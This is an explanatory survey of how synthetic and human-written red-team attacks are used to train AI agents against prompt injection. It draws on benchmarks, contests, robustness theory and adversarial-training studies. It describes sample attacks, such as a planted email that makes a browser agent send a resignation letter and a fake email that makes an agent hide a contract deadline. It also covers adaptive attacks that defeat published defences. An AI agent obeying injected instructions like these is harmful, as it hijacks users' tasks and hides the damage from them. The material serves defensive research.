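# Synthetic Red-Team Data and the Robustness of Deployed AI Agents to Human Attacks

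## Agents, attacks and training on attacks

Synthetic red-team data are attacks on an AI system that a model or a simple program, rather than a person, has written. Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its faults before somebody else does, and people first did this by hand for language models. Developers now use machine-written attacks both to test AI agents and to train them, mainly because people cannot write enough. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a post about the company's automated attacker, explains that human exercises produce useful examples, but not in the volume or variety that training needs. It is much less clear whether an agent trained on machine-written attacks will resist attacks by people.

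### From a poisoned email to a tool call

In this field, an agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as a browser, an email account or a terminal. It works in a loop, which *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes formally. The model starts with the developer's standing instructions and the user's task. It writes an action, usually a tool call. The tool returns text, which is added to the model's context, and the model chooses its next action based on the whole context. The loop ends when the model answers without calling a tool.

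Agents are vulnerable because language models work directly on text and have no formal way of telling instructions from data. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observed this in *AgentDojo*, which introduced what has become a standard test environment for agents. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) had already pointed out in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker needs no access to the chat. The attacker can leave instructions in a web page, a code repository or an email and wait for a model to read them. They named this indirect prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the chat.

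OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) demonstrates a complete attack on Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent that can click and type as its user would. The attacker sends the user an email containing an instruction to send a letter of resignation to the user's chief executive. Later, the user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While doing so, the agent comes across the email, and the email's text enters its context. The model treats the instruction as authoritative, so the agent sends the resignation letter and never writes the out-of-office reply.

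In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a public contest they ran, in which most scenarios required attackers to hide what had happened as well as manipulate the agent. In one scenario, a fake marketing email makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user sees nothing wrong and misses the deadline.

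People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, but the difference matters for training. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and the request itself is harmful, so the model can refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, the user asks for something harmless, and the attacker's instructions are mixed in with material the agent needs. Refusing would stop the attack but leave the user's task undone. If an email contains both a malicious instruction and the flight number the user wanted, the agent has to use the number and ignore the instruction. The plentiful evidence from chat jailbreaks therefore applies only partly to agents.

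### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training updates a defender on attacks so that it resists them and still finishes its task. The modern form comes from image recognition, where Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as two nested problems:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and L the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answer is. The attacker may add any change δ from a permitted set S, for instance a small shift in every pixel. The inner problem is to find the change that causes the greatest loss. The outer problem is to adjust the weights to minimize that loss, averaged over the data (the E). If the loss stays small for every change in S, the network is guaranteed to resist every permitted attack. Training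 agents on attacks follows the same method but lacks this guarantee, because nobody can write down the set S of all the emails a scammer might send.

For agents, the procedure that He and colleagues describe runs as follows.

1. Collect attacks that work. The developer pairs ordinary user tasks with attacker's tasks, plants candidate injections in simulated tool results, runs the agent, and keeps every injection that made it carry out the attacker's task.
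2. Add clean tasks, with no attack in them, so that the agent does not learn to distrust everything.
3. Update the model. Under imitation (supervised fine-tuning), the developer records what the agent did when nothing was wrong and trains it to take the same actions with the injection present. Under reinforcement learning, the agent acts for itself on the poisoned tasks and earns a reward of U × (1 − A), where U is 1 if it finished the user's task and A is 1 if it carried out the attacker's. Only an agent that does the first and avoids the second scores anything.
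4. Test on attacks and tasks that the training did not include. He and colleagues trained on 560 task pairs from one benchmark and tested on 40 from another, with three kinds of attack that were new to the defender.

The second step often works poorly. One defender, built on the small open model Llama-3.1-8B, completed 40.2% of clean tasks before training and 15.5% after imitation training on one generator's attacks. With reinforcement learning on the same attacks, it completed 29.9%. The score likely fell after imitation training because the agent learned to stop whenever it read a sentence that sounded like an order, and many legitimate emails contain such sentences. The reward in step 3 is also flawed because an agent that ignores the injection but then gives up on the task scores zero, the same as one that obeys it.

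Careful studies report benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks, alongside the attack success rate (ASR), because an agent that fails at ordinary tasks can also have a low ASR. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested a filter, a separate program that screens text for injections. The filter cut the ASR of a fixed attack on DeepSeek-v4-Pro to 0.0%, but benign utility fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. An attack that adapted to the filter still succeeded in 8.2% of cases.

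A model can also appear to resist an attack because it is unable to carry out the attacker's task. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker models often fail at the attacker's task even when they follow the injected instructions. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a partial check that their environment allows, in which researchers give the model the attacker's task as an ordinary request and see whether it can complete it.

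### What a success rate measures

Studies calculate attack success rate (ASR) in several ways. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, contestants made 271,588 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, a rate of 3.2%. But they asked for a verdict on only 67,634 of those attempts, after seeing the agent's response, and the same successes make up 12.8% of that smaller total. Across the 13 models, the rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Even the lowest rate leaves some risk, because an attacker can try again. A hundred independent attempts at 0.5% each would succeed at least once about 39% of the time, though this is only a rough guide because real attempts are not independent. Other studies count test cases and treat a case as lost if any of several attacks succeeds, which gives higher figures for the same defender.

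The way attacks reach the defender makes an even larger difference. A replay test uses attacks recorded earlier, usually against other models. In a live test, a person or program attacks the defender, sees how it responds and revises the attack. Replay can understate a model's vulnerability, as the same contest shows. Its organisers published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen, an open-weight model, and on none of the closed models. Replaying those 95 against the closed models would give an ASR of zero, yet contestants working live broke every model in the competition.

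Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, showed the same gap across 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates (ASRs) near zero. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, had an ASR of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks and 96% under an automated search that revised its attacks in response to the defender. Live testing takes many attempts, though. The search attacks that He and colleagues used took roughly 250 on each pair of tasks.

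### Where the attacks come from

In 2016 users goaded Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, into sending racist messages to its followers, and Microsoft took it down. That episode and the expense of having people look for such failures by hand motivated Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) to automate the search in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. They had one language model write questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters and used a classifier to flag offensive replies. Later that year Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, published a large set of attacks that crowdworkers had written against Anthropic's models. Successful attacks could do more harm once models became agents, and reinforcement learning became the usual way to build an attacker. The attacker OpenAI trained for Atlas drafts an injection, runs it against a simulated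 copy of the victim, reads the trace of what the victim did, and revises the injection before settling on a final version. Training its successor, GPT-Red, took about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs, according to Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) in *GPT-Red*.

Developers today can draw on six kinds of source.

| Source | Volume in one example | Cost | Realism |
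|---|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | 38,961 attacks from 324 people (Ganguli and colleagues) | Mostly $7.50 to $9.50 per five conversations | Human ingenuity, but on a piece rate and against chatbots |
| Public contests | 8,648 successes from 464 people (Dziemian and colleagues) | $40,000 in prizes, plus the organisers' work | People who revise live, with more information than most real attackers have |
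| Templates | One fixed text across 629 test cases (Debenedetti and colleagues) | Almost nothing | Low |
| Prompted models | 500,000 questions, 18,444 of them successful (Perez and colleagues) | Computing time and a few minutes of prompt-writing | Fluent text, with no feedback from the target |
| Trained generators | 1,671 to 7,132 successful injections per run (He and colleagues) | A training run, small or enormous | Feedback from the target, but a tendency to repeat |
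| Mixtures | A generator trained on about 50,000 human examples, which Perez and colleagues cite | Human pay and computing time | Depends on the human examples |

Machine-generated attacks are much cheaper than human ones. The contest's prize money came to about $4.60 per successful attack, which is cheap for expert labour but far too expensive for someone who wants a million. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) notes that the expense keeps large human exercises rare outside industry.

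The number of attacks from any source, however, overstates their variety. In the study by Ganguli and colleagues, about 50 of the crowdworkers wrote some 80% of the nearly 39,000 attacks, so the set mostly reflects their habits. Generators can produce even less variety. When Perez and colleagues trained theirs hard by reinforcement learning, over 40% of its questions drew an offensive reply, against 3.7% for plain prompting, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". The generator kept repeating one question that worked, which researchers call mode collapse. In newer generators the repetition is subtler, because they express one strategy in many different wordings.

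Attacks are harder to rank by realism. The contestants were people, but they were shown the whole conversation up to the injection and the exact tool call they had to provoke. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single injection, and make no claim about how often real attacks happen. Machine attacks can match human ones on some measures and still differ in how they provoke the target. With gentler training, the generator built by Perez and colleagues wrote questions for a chatbot that were about as effective as those of paid human adversaries and, measured by word overlap, about as varied. Yet 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of the generated ones.

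Synthetic and human attack data are not fully separate. The classifier that Perez and colleagues used to identify successful attacks was trained on conversations written by human adversaries. OpenAI says it can feed real attackers' techniques into its automated loop. A developer who reports training on synthetic attacks may well be training indirectly on human ideas, which is probably good for the agent but makes the two sources harder to compare.

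### Three questions that get confused

Whether machines find more attacks than people depends on the machine. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues found that their automated search succeeded 69% of the time on a selected subset of scenarios, while their human contestants collectively succeeded 100% of the time. A year later, OpenAI reported that GPT-Red broke 84% of a set of contest scenarios, while people broke 13%. Wallace and colleagues add that this does not mean GPT-Red is better than people everywhere.

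Training on machine-written attacks can work extremely well against the generator that supplied them. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections.

*Does that training stop new attacks that people devise?* Anyone who deploys an agent needs to know this, and good results on the other two questions don't settle it. Suppose human attackers use ten strategies, and a generator finds six of them plus twenty that no person would think of. A defender trained on all 26 may resist the generator almost perfectly, but the other four human strategies still work, and a patient attacker needs only one. Training on human-written attacks that cover eight of the ten might still protect the agent less well, if there are too few examples of each strategy for the defender to learn to resist it.

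OpenAI reported that its attacker model for Atlas produced strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports. The strategies that people found and the model missed matter more for defending against human attackers, but the post gives no count of them.

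## What theory says about transfer from one attack source to another

A strategy missing from the training data does harm in proportion to how often attackers use it and how often it works. Suppose each attempt uses a single strategy s. Let p(s) be the share of human attempts that use it, and f(s) the share of those attempts on which the defender fails. The ASR per attempt is then

ASR = Σ p(s) × f(s)

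summed over every strategy that people use. Some of these strategies appear in the defender's training data and some don't. Let u be the share of human attempts that use uncovered strategies, a the defender's average failure rate on covered strategies, and b its average failure rate on uncovered ones. The sum becomes

ASR = (1 − u) × a + u × b

Training on more attacks of the kinds already in the data lowers a. It does not change u or, to a first approximation, b.

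In an invented example, a defender fails on 2% of attempts that use covered strategies and 40% of attempts that use uncovered ones, and 10% of human attempts use uncovered strategies. Covered strategies contribute 1.8 percentage points to the ASR and uncovered ones contribute 4.0, for a total of 5.8%. Uncovered strategies therefore account for more than two thirds of the successes, although they make up only a tenth of the attempts.

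| Situation | ASR per attempt | Chance of at least one success in ten independent tries |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5.8% | 45% |
| Developer halves failures on covered strategies | 4.9% | 39% |
| Developer covers half of the uncovered share | 3.9% | 33% |
| Attacker knows an uncovered strategy and uses only that | 40% | 99% |

A defender that never failed on a covered strategy would still have an ASR of 4.0% against people. The defender in the example has an ASR of 2% against a generator that uses only covered strategies.

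Whether a developer should look for new strategies or collect more examples of old ones depends on how well trained the defender already is. Covering half of the uncovered share helps more than halving the failures on covered strategies whenever u is greater than a/b, which is 5% in the example. Early in training, when the defender might fail on 20% of covered attempts, the threshold is 50%, and the developer does better by collecting more examples of old strategies. A huge, repetitive set of synthetic attacks can therefore help a lot at first and very little later.

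Attackers who can see what works move to the gap, so covering half of the uncovered strategies may only lengthen their search. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, a paper about an automated attacker that works through a catalogue of injection techniques, therefore treat robustness as a minimum:

R = min over c of R(c)

where R(c) is the defender's survival rate against a best-effort attacker who uses only techniques of class c. A test that omits some classes takes the minimum over a smaller set, so it can only overstate robustness or get it right. They cite Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash, which survived a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios but survived in only 36% when the attacker had to stick to text that fakes the start of a new turn in the conversation. The general attacker could presumably have tried that too, but its search evidently didn't exhaust the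 technique.

The sum is too simple in two ways. First, attackers combine strategies, and it isn't obvious whether a new combination of familiar ones counts as covered. The median injection template in the catalogue's source material uses three techniques at once. Second, training on covered strategies can change b, sometimes for the worse. In an experiment that Damianakis and Psounis cite, adding machine-written attacks that clustered on two templates raised the ASR of an unseen family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%.

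### Bounds from image recognition

Researchers in image recognition have proved limits on how much robustness a classifier can lose when it moves from substitute data to the real thing. Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, wanted to know when a classifier trained on generated images stays robust on real ones. They measured robustness as the average distance from an image to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong:

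Rob(h, D) = E[ min of d(x, x′) over all x′ with h(x′) ≠ y ]

Here h is the classifier, D the distribution of images x with their correct labels y, and d a measure of distance. If D is the real distribution and G the generated one, then for any classifier

| Rob(h, G) − Rob(h, D) | ≤ W(D, G)

W is the conditional Wasserstein distance. It is the smallest average distance that can be achieved by pairing generated images with real ones of the same class, averaged over the classes. The theorem assumes that each class makes up the same share of both distributions.

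The proof uses the triangle inequality. Each real image is paired with a generated image that has the same label, so any input that counts as a mistake for one also counts as a mistake for the other. The input's distance from the real image is at most its distance from the generated image plus the distance between the two images. Averaging over all pairs gives the bound in one direction, and swapping the roles of the real and generated images gives it in the other.

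Sehwag and colleagues use this bound to analyze how robust a classifier trained on generated images will be on real ones. Its robustness on real images is at least its robustness on the training examples minus two penalties, one for having seen only a finite sample and one for the difference between the two distributions. Generating more images shrinks only the sampling penalty. Mixing in real data reduces the other, and if a fraction p of the training distribution is real, the bound falls to (1 − p) × W. Making 1% of a training set human-written therefore lowers the bound by only 1%, although a developer can give those examples extra weight. The bound is tight, since for any given classifier some substitute distribution has a gap exactly equal to it. They leave open whether a particular training method might do much better on average.

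Their experiments are encouraging for synthetic data. For each of seven generators, they trained a classifier on a million generated images and tested it on real images under attack. The share classified correctly ranged from 32.4% for the worst generator to 53.1% for the best, compared with 48.7% for a classifier trained on the 50,000 real images. The best generator's images probably beat the real ones because there were twenty times as many. The generator with the best score on the usual measure of realism did not produce the most robust classifier. A better predictor of robustness was how hard it is to tell generated images from real ones after an attacker has slightly altered both. This is a reason not to assume that fluent, plausible-looking synthetic emails make good training data for agents.

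In this work the images are synthetic, but the attacker has the same powers in training and in testing, whereas with agents the training attacks come from a different source than the real ones. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) addresses that case. The developer trains against a source threat model S, the set of altered inputs that the training attacker may produce from each original. The real attacker has a larger target set T, which contains S. L(f, S) and L(f, T) are the average losses of the classifier f when the attacker picks the worst input from each set.

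They divide the classifier f into a feature extractor h, which turns an input into a list of numbers, and a top layer, which turns those numbers into a label. The variation of h is how far an attacker can move the numbers:

V(h, T) = E[ max of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ over x₁, x₂ in T(x) ]

Their theorem is that

L(f, T) − L(f, S) ≤ ρ × σ × V(h, T)

where ρ and σ (Lipschitz constants) cap how fast the loss and the top layer can change when their inputs change. In words, if no attack in the larger set can move the features much, then the attacks left out of training can't do much more harm than the ones included.

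The developer doesn't know T and so can't measure V(h, T). Dai and colleagues therefore assume an expansion function, a rule that converts variation across S, which the developer can measure, into a ceiling on variation across T. The rule has to hold for every feature extractor that the model could learn. They prove that one exists for linear feature extractors under attacks that make bounded changes to the pixels. They also show that none exists if S contains only the unaltered input, because the variation across S is then zero for every extractor, while the variation across T could be anything. An agent may be in much the same position when it faces a strategy unrelated to any in its training data.

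The gap can be large in practice. One of their image classifiers, trained against one kind of small pixel change, was right 47.5% of the time under that attack. When the attacker could also choose larger changes, spatial warping or recolouring, accuracy fell to 2.5%. Penalising variation during training raised this to 12.6%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 82.8% to 72.9%. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, had already found that the image defences of the time gave little protection against attacks they had not been trained on.

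This theory applies only loosely to language agents. Images have a natural measure of distance, and a small enough distance leaves the content unchanged. Nobody has an equivalent for emails. Adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction. Two injections can also use the same strategy but share almost no words because, as He and colleagues point out, details such as addresses and account numbers dominate the comparison. Without a suitable distance, W has no useful value. Agents also produce a series of tool calls instead of one label from a fixed list, so it is unclear what equal shares of each label would mean. The constants ρ and σ are probably so large for a language model that the bound would allow any failure rate. Even for images, Dai and colleagues concede that their bounds "can be quite loose".

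People also change their attacks once they meet the new defender, whereas Sehwag and colleagues compare two fixed distributions. Dai and colleagues allow the attacker to pick the worst attack in T, but nobody can write T down for agents. So neither result gives a developer a number to use. Both support the general argument that an agent's failure rate against people is at most its failure rate against the generator plus a gap, and that more attacks from the same generator don't close the gap.

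### Estimating the strategies nobody has seen

A developer would like to know u before attackers reveal it. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on a similar problem while breaking German ciphers at Bletchley Park. To use their method, the developer collects n attacks, labels each with its strategy, and counts the strategies that appear exactly once. If there are K of these, the chance that the next attack uses a strategy absent from the sample is roughly K/n. With 1,000 attacks and 30 such strategies, the estimate is 3%.

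This works because each attack in the sample can be treated as if it were the next to arrive after all the others. It would be new if its strategy appears exactly once in the full sample. This is true of K of the n attacks, so the share that would have been new is K/n.

The estimate is fairly rough. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case mean squared error between 0.608/n and 0.617/n for n attacks. With 1,000 attacks, the typical error in the worst case is about 2.5 percentage points, nearly as large as the 3% itself. No method gets the proportions right for every possible distribution, as *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes, so some assumption about how common the rare strategies are has to come from outside the sample.

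Attack data also violate the usual conditions. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which applies the estimate to false statements by language models, gives guarantees for samples drawn independently from one unchanging distribution. A generator's distribution changes as it trains, and a paid tester who finds an attack that works tends to write it again, so the samples are not independent.

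The estimate also depends on what counts as the same strategy. The catalogue that Damianakis and Psounis use has six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. A large sample sorted into six classes will probably have no class with just one attack in it, so the estimate will be zero. The same attacks sorted into 132 sub-techniques could easily give a few per cent. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) extends the method by counting an attack as new if no other lies within a chosen radius. This avoids the labels, but somebody has to choose the radius, and text again lacks a good distance measure.

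A larger difficulty for synthetic data is that the estimate applies only to the source of the sample. Suppose a generator writes 10,000 attacks and only five strategies appear exactly once. The estimate is 0.05%, which means the generator's next attack will almost certainly repeat a strategy it has already used. It doesn't predict what a person will try. Mode collapse makes the estimate look even better, because a generator that keeps repeating three strategies will soon have an estimated unseen share of zero. This could easily happen, since He and colleagues found that two generators' coverage of an unseen family of attacks levelled off early in training.

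To learn how people attack, the developer needs a sample of human attacks. The share of these that use strategies missing from the training data is a direct estimate of u. The Turing–Good method can then estimate the probability that the next human attack will use a strategy found in neither the training data nor the human sample. Both estimates describe the people who supplied the attacks, and contestants or paid testers may differ from criminals.

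Comparing the two sources also gives a rough idea of how many strategies both have missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking and releasing animals and then counting how many they catch again. If people and a generator each find 40 strategies and 35 are the same, the ecologists' formula gives a total of 40 × 40 / 35, or about 46. If only four are the same, it gives 400. The formula assumes that the two searches are independent and that every strategy is equally easy to find. Training the generator on human examples breaks the first assumption and makes the search look more complete than it is.

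### Learning patterns or learning a rule

A defender may be able to resist strategies it never met in training, although the analysis so far has assumed otherwise. Every indirect prompt injection relies on the agent following instructions from text that has no authority to give them. An agent that had learned never to do this would resist unfamiliar strategies as easily as familiar ones, so the coverage of strategies in its training wouldn't matter.

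Software can enforce something close to the rule. CaMeL is a system that works out the agent's steps from the user's request and doesn't let untrusted text alter them. It resists injections by construction, so rewording the injection can't test it, as Damianakis and Psounis observe. This shows that the rule can protect an agent, but it doesn't show whether training can teach a model to follow it.

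Some results suggest that a defence trained on one kind of attack can work against others, at least in part. SecAlign, which fine-tunes a model on two simple kinds of injection, reportedly held up against stronger kinds it hadn't seen. He et al. train their agent to reason explicitly about which text is data and which is instruction before it acts. They still go to great trouble to vary the attacks, so they evidently don't expect this reasoning to be enough on its own.

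Controlled experiments give more support to the idea that models learn patterns. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to distinguish the developer's instructions from the user's text. They found that the models often relied on the type of task or on how close a passage was to the beginning of the input, clues that happened to work in the training data. More varied data removed some of these shortcuts, but mostly one at a time. Changing how the model encodes the positions of words, to strengthen the signal that marks where each role begins, helped it distinguish the roles more clearly.

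Shortcuts also cause false alarms. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) describes defences that reject safe text because it resembles the attacks they were trained on, and that do worse on harmless requests about topics missing from their training data. A model that had learned the rule for who may give it instructions should do neither. These findings come from supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning on a much larger scale may work better. Still, they make it unwise to infer from a low ASR that a model has learned the rule.

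The rule is also harder to state than it looks, because users ask agents to follow the installation steps on a web page or do what a colleague's email requests, which gives some instructions in outside text authority. Anthropic found that training a model to recognise injections in tool results left early versions more likely to follow instructions planted in text that the user had pasted in, according to Damianakis and Psounis. Those versions may have failed to learn the rule, or they may equally have learned a slightly wrong one, that tool results are suspect and the user's messages are safe.

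A model with the right rule could still apply it to the wrong text. Damianakis and Psounis cite research in which models internally represented injected text as the user's own when it was written in the user's style, even inside the markers for tool output. The attacker then doesn't have to persuade the agent to obey a third party, because the agent already takes the injected text to be from its user. The training data's coverage would still matter for such a model, mainly its coverage of ways to disguise where text came from.

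In practice a defender probably learns a mixture, and even a partial rule helps a lot. Suppose the agent in the earlier example failed on 80% of all attempts before training. Its 40% failure rate on uncovered strategies then means that training halved the failures on those strategies without any examples of them. If training had removed 95% of these failures, the rate would be 4% and the overall ASR 2.2%, well below the 3.9% from covering half of the missing strategies. An attacker who knows the gap would succeed at least once in ten independent tries about 34% of the time, down from 99%.

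If defenders mainly learn patterns, they should fail much more often against any strategy that the developer withholds from training, and adding new wordings of old strategies to the training data should soon stop helping. Training on human-written attacks should protect better than training on synthetic ones where the human attacks include strategies that the generator misses, and worse where the reverse is true. Harmless emails full of commands should also confuse the agent. If defenders mainly learn the rule, a withheld strategy should work about as rarely as a familiar one, and it should hardly matter whether a person or a machine wrote the training attacks, provided they appear in enough different contexts.

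A developer can test this by leaving out one strategy at a time, retraining, and comparing the failure rates a and b. The test has to use adaptive attacks, because Meta SecAlign, SecAlign's successor, also seemed to have learned the rule until Nasr and colleagues attacked it that way.

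## Experiments that compare human-written and machine-generated training data

*Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to a direct comparison. It tested whether training on machine-written questions makes a reading comprehension model harder for people to fool. The model answers questions about a Wikipedia passage by selecting a few words from it. People attack the model by writing questions that other people can answer but the model gets wrong.

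The human-written questions came from two datasets. SQuAD, a standard collection, supplied 87,599 ordinary questions. AdversarialQA supplied another 30,000, which crowdworkers had written while trying to make one of three models answer incorrectly. The models, from weakest to strongest, were BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. A three-step pipeline generated the synthetic questions.

1. One model marks words in a passage that could be the answer to a question.
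2. A generator, trained on 10,000 of the ordinary questions and on the adversarial ones, writes a question to fit each answer.
3. Six question-answering models try the question. If at least five give the intended answer, the question stays as it is. Otherwise, if at least two agree on an answer, that becomes the correct one. If no two agree, the pipeline drops the question.

Bartolo and colleagues then trained four versions of one model and ran a randomised trial in which each crowdworker attacked one version without knowing which. Workers earned 20 cents per question, plus 50 cents whenever the model got a valid question wrong, and an expert checked every apparent success. The table gives the share of live questions that fooled each version, averaged over workers, and each version's F1 score on recorded AdversarialQA questions. F1 measures how much the model's answers overlap with the correct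 ones, here out of 100.

| Training data | Recorded questions that beat BiDAF | Recorded questions that beat BERT | Recorded questions that beat RoBERTa | Live questions that fooled the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human questions | 64.2 | 43.3 | 26.4 | 20.7% |
| The above plus human adversarial questions | 73.9 | 64.8 | 53.1 | 17.6% |
| The above plus 314,811 synthetic questions | 76.0 | 68.3 | 58.0 | 8.8% |
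| The above plus 1.5 million more synthetic questions | 76.2 | 68.9 | 57.8 | 12.3% |

Training on human adversarial questions lowered the rate at which people fooled the model from 20.7% to 17.6%, and adding synthetic questions then halved it to 8.8%. The human data appeared more useful on the replay test, which used recorded questions that had beaten RoBERTa. There it doubled the score, and synthetic data then added only 4.9 points. This is probably because the recorded questions come from the same exercise as the human adversarial training data, in which the same kind of worker tried to beat the same three models. A developer who ran only the replay test would have concluded that the synthetic questions added little.

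Adding a further 1.5 million synthetic questions, written about passages from outside SQuAD, left the replay scores almost unchanged. The rate at which the model was fooled rose somewhat, to 12.3%, though this could be chance. Either way, the results give no evidence that running the same generator for longer would keep improving a model.

Nobody in the trial attacked a model trained on synthetic questions alone. On recorded questions, the best such model, trained on 380,785 synthetic questions, trailed one trained on both human sets by 2.2 points on questions that had beaten BiDAF, 6.6 on those that had beaten BERT and 8.3 on those that had beaten RoBERTa. The gap was wider when the human writers had to beat a stronger model, so the generator may have learned people's easier tricks and missed some of the harder ones. The replay test also favours human data here, for the reason already given.

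The trial is good evidence that synthetic data can add a lot of protection against human attacks when a developer already has examples of them to train on. It is weaker evidence about agents because the crowdworkers had to ask fair questions with one right answer. Someone who plants a prompt injection can write anything and isn't trying to get the agent to answer a question.

### What human attackers add

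Human-written attacks are hardly worth paying for if ordinary human writing trains a model just as well. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) compared the two in a randomised study that took seven months and cost about $50,000. The researchers asked 741 workers to write five questions on each of a series of short Wikipedia passages. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool a similar model called ELECTRA, and a third wrote ordinary questions with no model to fool. The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of adversarial and ordinary questions, about 11,300 of each in the comparison that used BERT.

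Training on adversarial questions helped most on other adversarial questions. A RoBERTa model trained on questions that had fooled BERT got 21.9% of the hardest AdversarialQA set exactly right, compared with 12.8% for one trained on ordinary questions. But when the researchers trained BERT itself, ordinary questions gave significantly better results on nine of 12 outside datasets, by more than 10 percentage points on six of them. One of the exceptions was DROP, a dataset that people had also written to beat a model.

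Part of the reason is that people trying to fool a model stop asking questions it can answer. In a test set of 1,130 ordinary questions, 148 began with "when". Only 50 did in a set of 1,130 questions that had fooled BERT, probably because BERT was good at dates and the workers writing the questions noticed. A training set built from such attacks has many examples of what the target model does badly but too few of everything else, which for an agent includes the user's ordinary work.

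Kaushik and colleagues also compared models trained only on questions that had fooled BERT with models trained on a random sample of the same workers' attempts, including those that failed. The random sample usually gave better results. On a set of biomedical questions, for example, BERT got 23.5% exactly right after training on the successful questions, 30.3% after training on the random sample and 35.1% after training on ordinary questions. Questions that fool a model may more often be ambiguous or wrong. Developers who train agents commonly keep only the injections that worked, so it would be worth testing whether training on failed attempts also helps.

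These results come from a single round of attacks. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. Their model had to decide whether a sentence follows from a paragraph, and they used only ten paragraphs so that it would improve quickly. One group of workers wrote sentences without a model, a second tried to fool a fixed model, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after each round. Each group wrote 11,000 sentences. The test set was about 1,000 sentences that experts wrote without trying to fool a model.

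After four rounds, training on ordinary sentences had produced the most accurate model. After 20, training on sentences aimed at the retrained model worked best, giving 26% fewer errors than training on ordinary sentences. The workers who targeted the retrained model had written more varied and complicated sentences, and the complexity kept rising over the rounds. A study that stops after one round may therefore underestimate what human attackers can contribute.

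Each adversarial sentence cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, and the benefit did not extend to standard tests with other paragraphs, where all three models did about as well as the model the researchers had started from. The adversarial sentences did help a different model, ALBERT, which reached 85.8% accuracy with them and 83.1% with ordinary ones. This is encouraging for developers, who often replace their models and would like to keep their attack data.

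Running many rounds of attacks is slow and expensive with people and much cheaper with a generator. Besides producing more attacks, a trained generator can search for new weaknesses every time the defender changes. This helps only if the generator keeps finding new kinds of attack from round to round, as the human workers did.

### How long it takes people to find a failure

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured robustness by how long people took to break a model. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to block story continuations in which a character gets hurt. An attack succeeded if a passage containing an injury got past the classifier.

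The researchers began with 166,210 labelled passages, mostly drawn from fan fiction, and trained four classifiers. The first was trained only on these passages. The second was also trained on attacks that contractors had written by hand. The third added paraphrases of those attacks by GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. The fourth added attacks that contractors had written with a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. Each time the researchers added attacks, they removed the same number of ordinary passages to keep the total constant.

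| Source of attacks | Passages | Share in which people found an injury | Working attacks (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors alone | 1,492 | 46% | 690 |
| GPT-3 paraphrases | 12,514 | 21% | 2,600 |
| Contractors with the tool | 4,904 | 62% | 3,000 |

Contractors working by hand needed an average of 20 minutes to beat the original classifier and 44 minutes to beat the final one. With the tool, they needed 13 minutes and 26 minutes. The tool therefore sped up the attackers by nearly as much as the training slowed them down.

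The time rose with each successive classifier when measured with tool-assisted attacks, so the paraphrases appear to have helped. How much they helped is hard to tell, because no classifier was trained on the paraphrases without the human originals. GPT-3 multiplied the number of passages by more than eight but the number of working attacks by less than four, since most of its paraphrases no longer described an injury. It also changed only the wording, so the paraphrases gave the classifier more examples of strategies that were already in its training data.

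Attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier classifiers. The remaining failures were mostly old weaknesses, and training seems to have created few new ones. The improvement did not show up on the ordinary test data, where each of the four classifiers missed two or three injuries out of 2,447.

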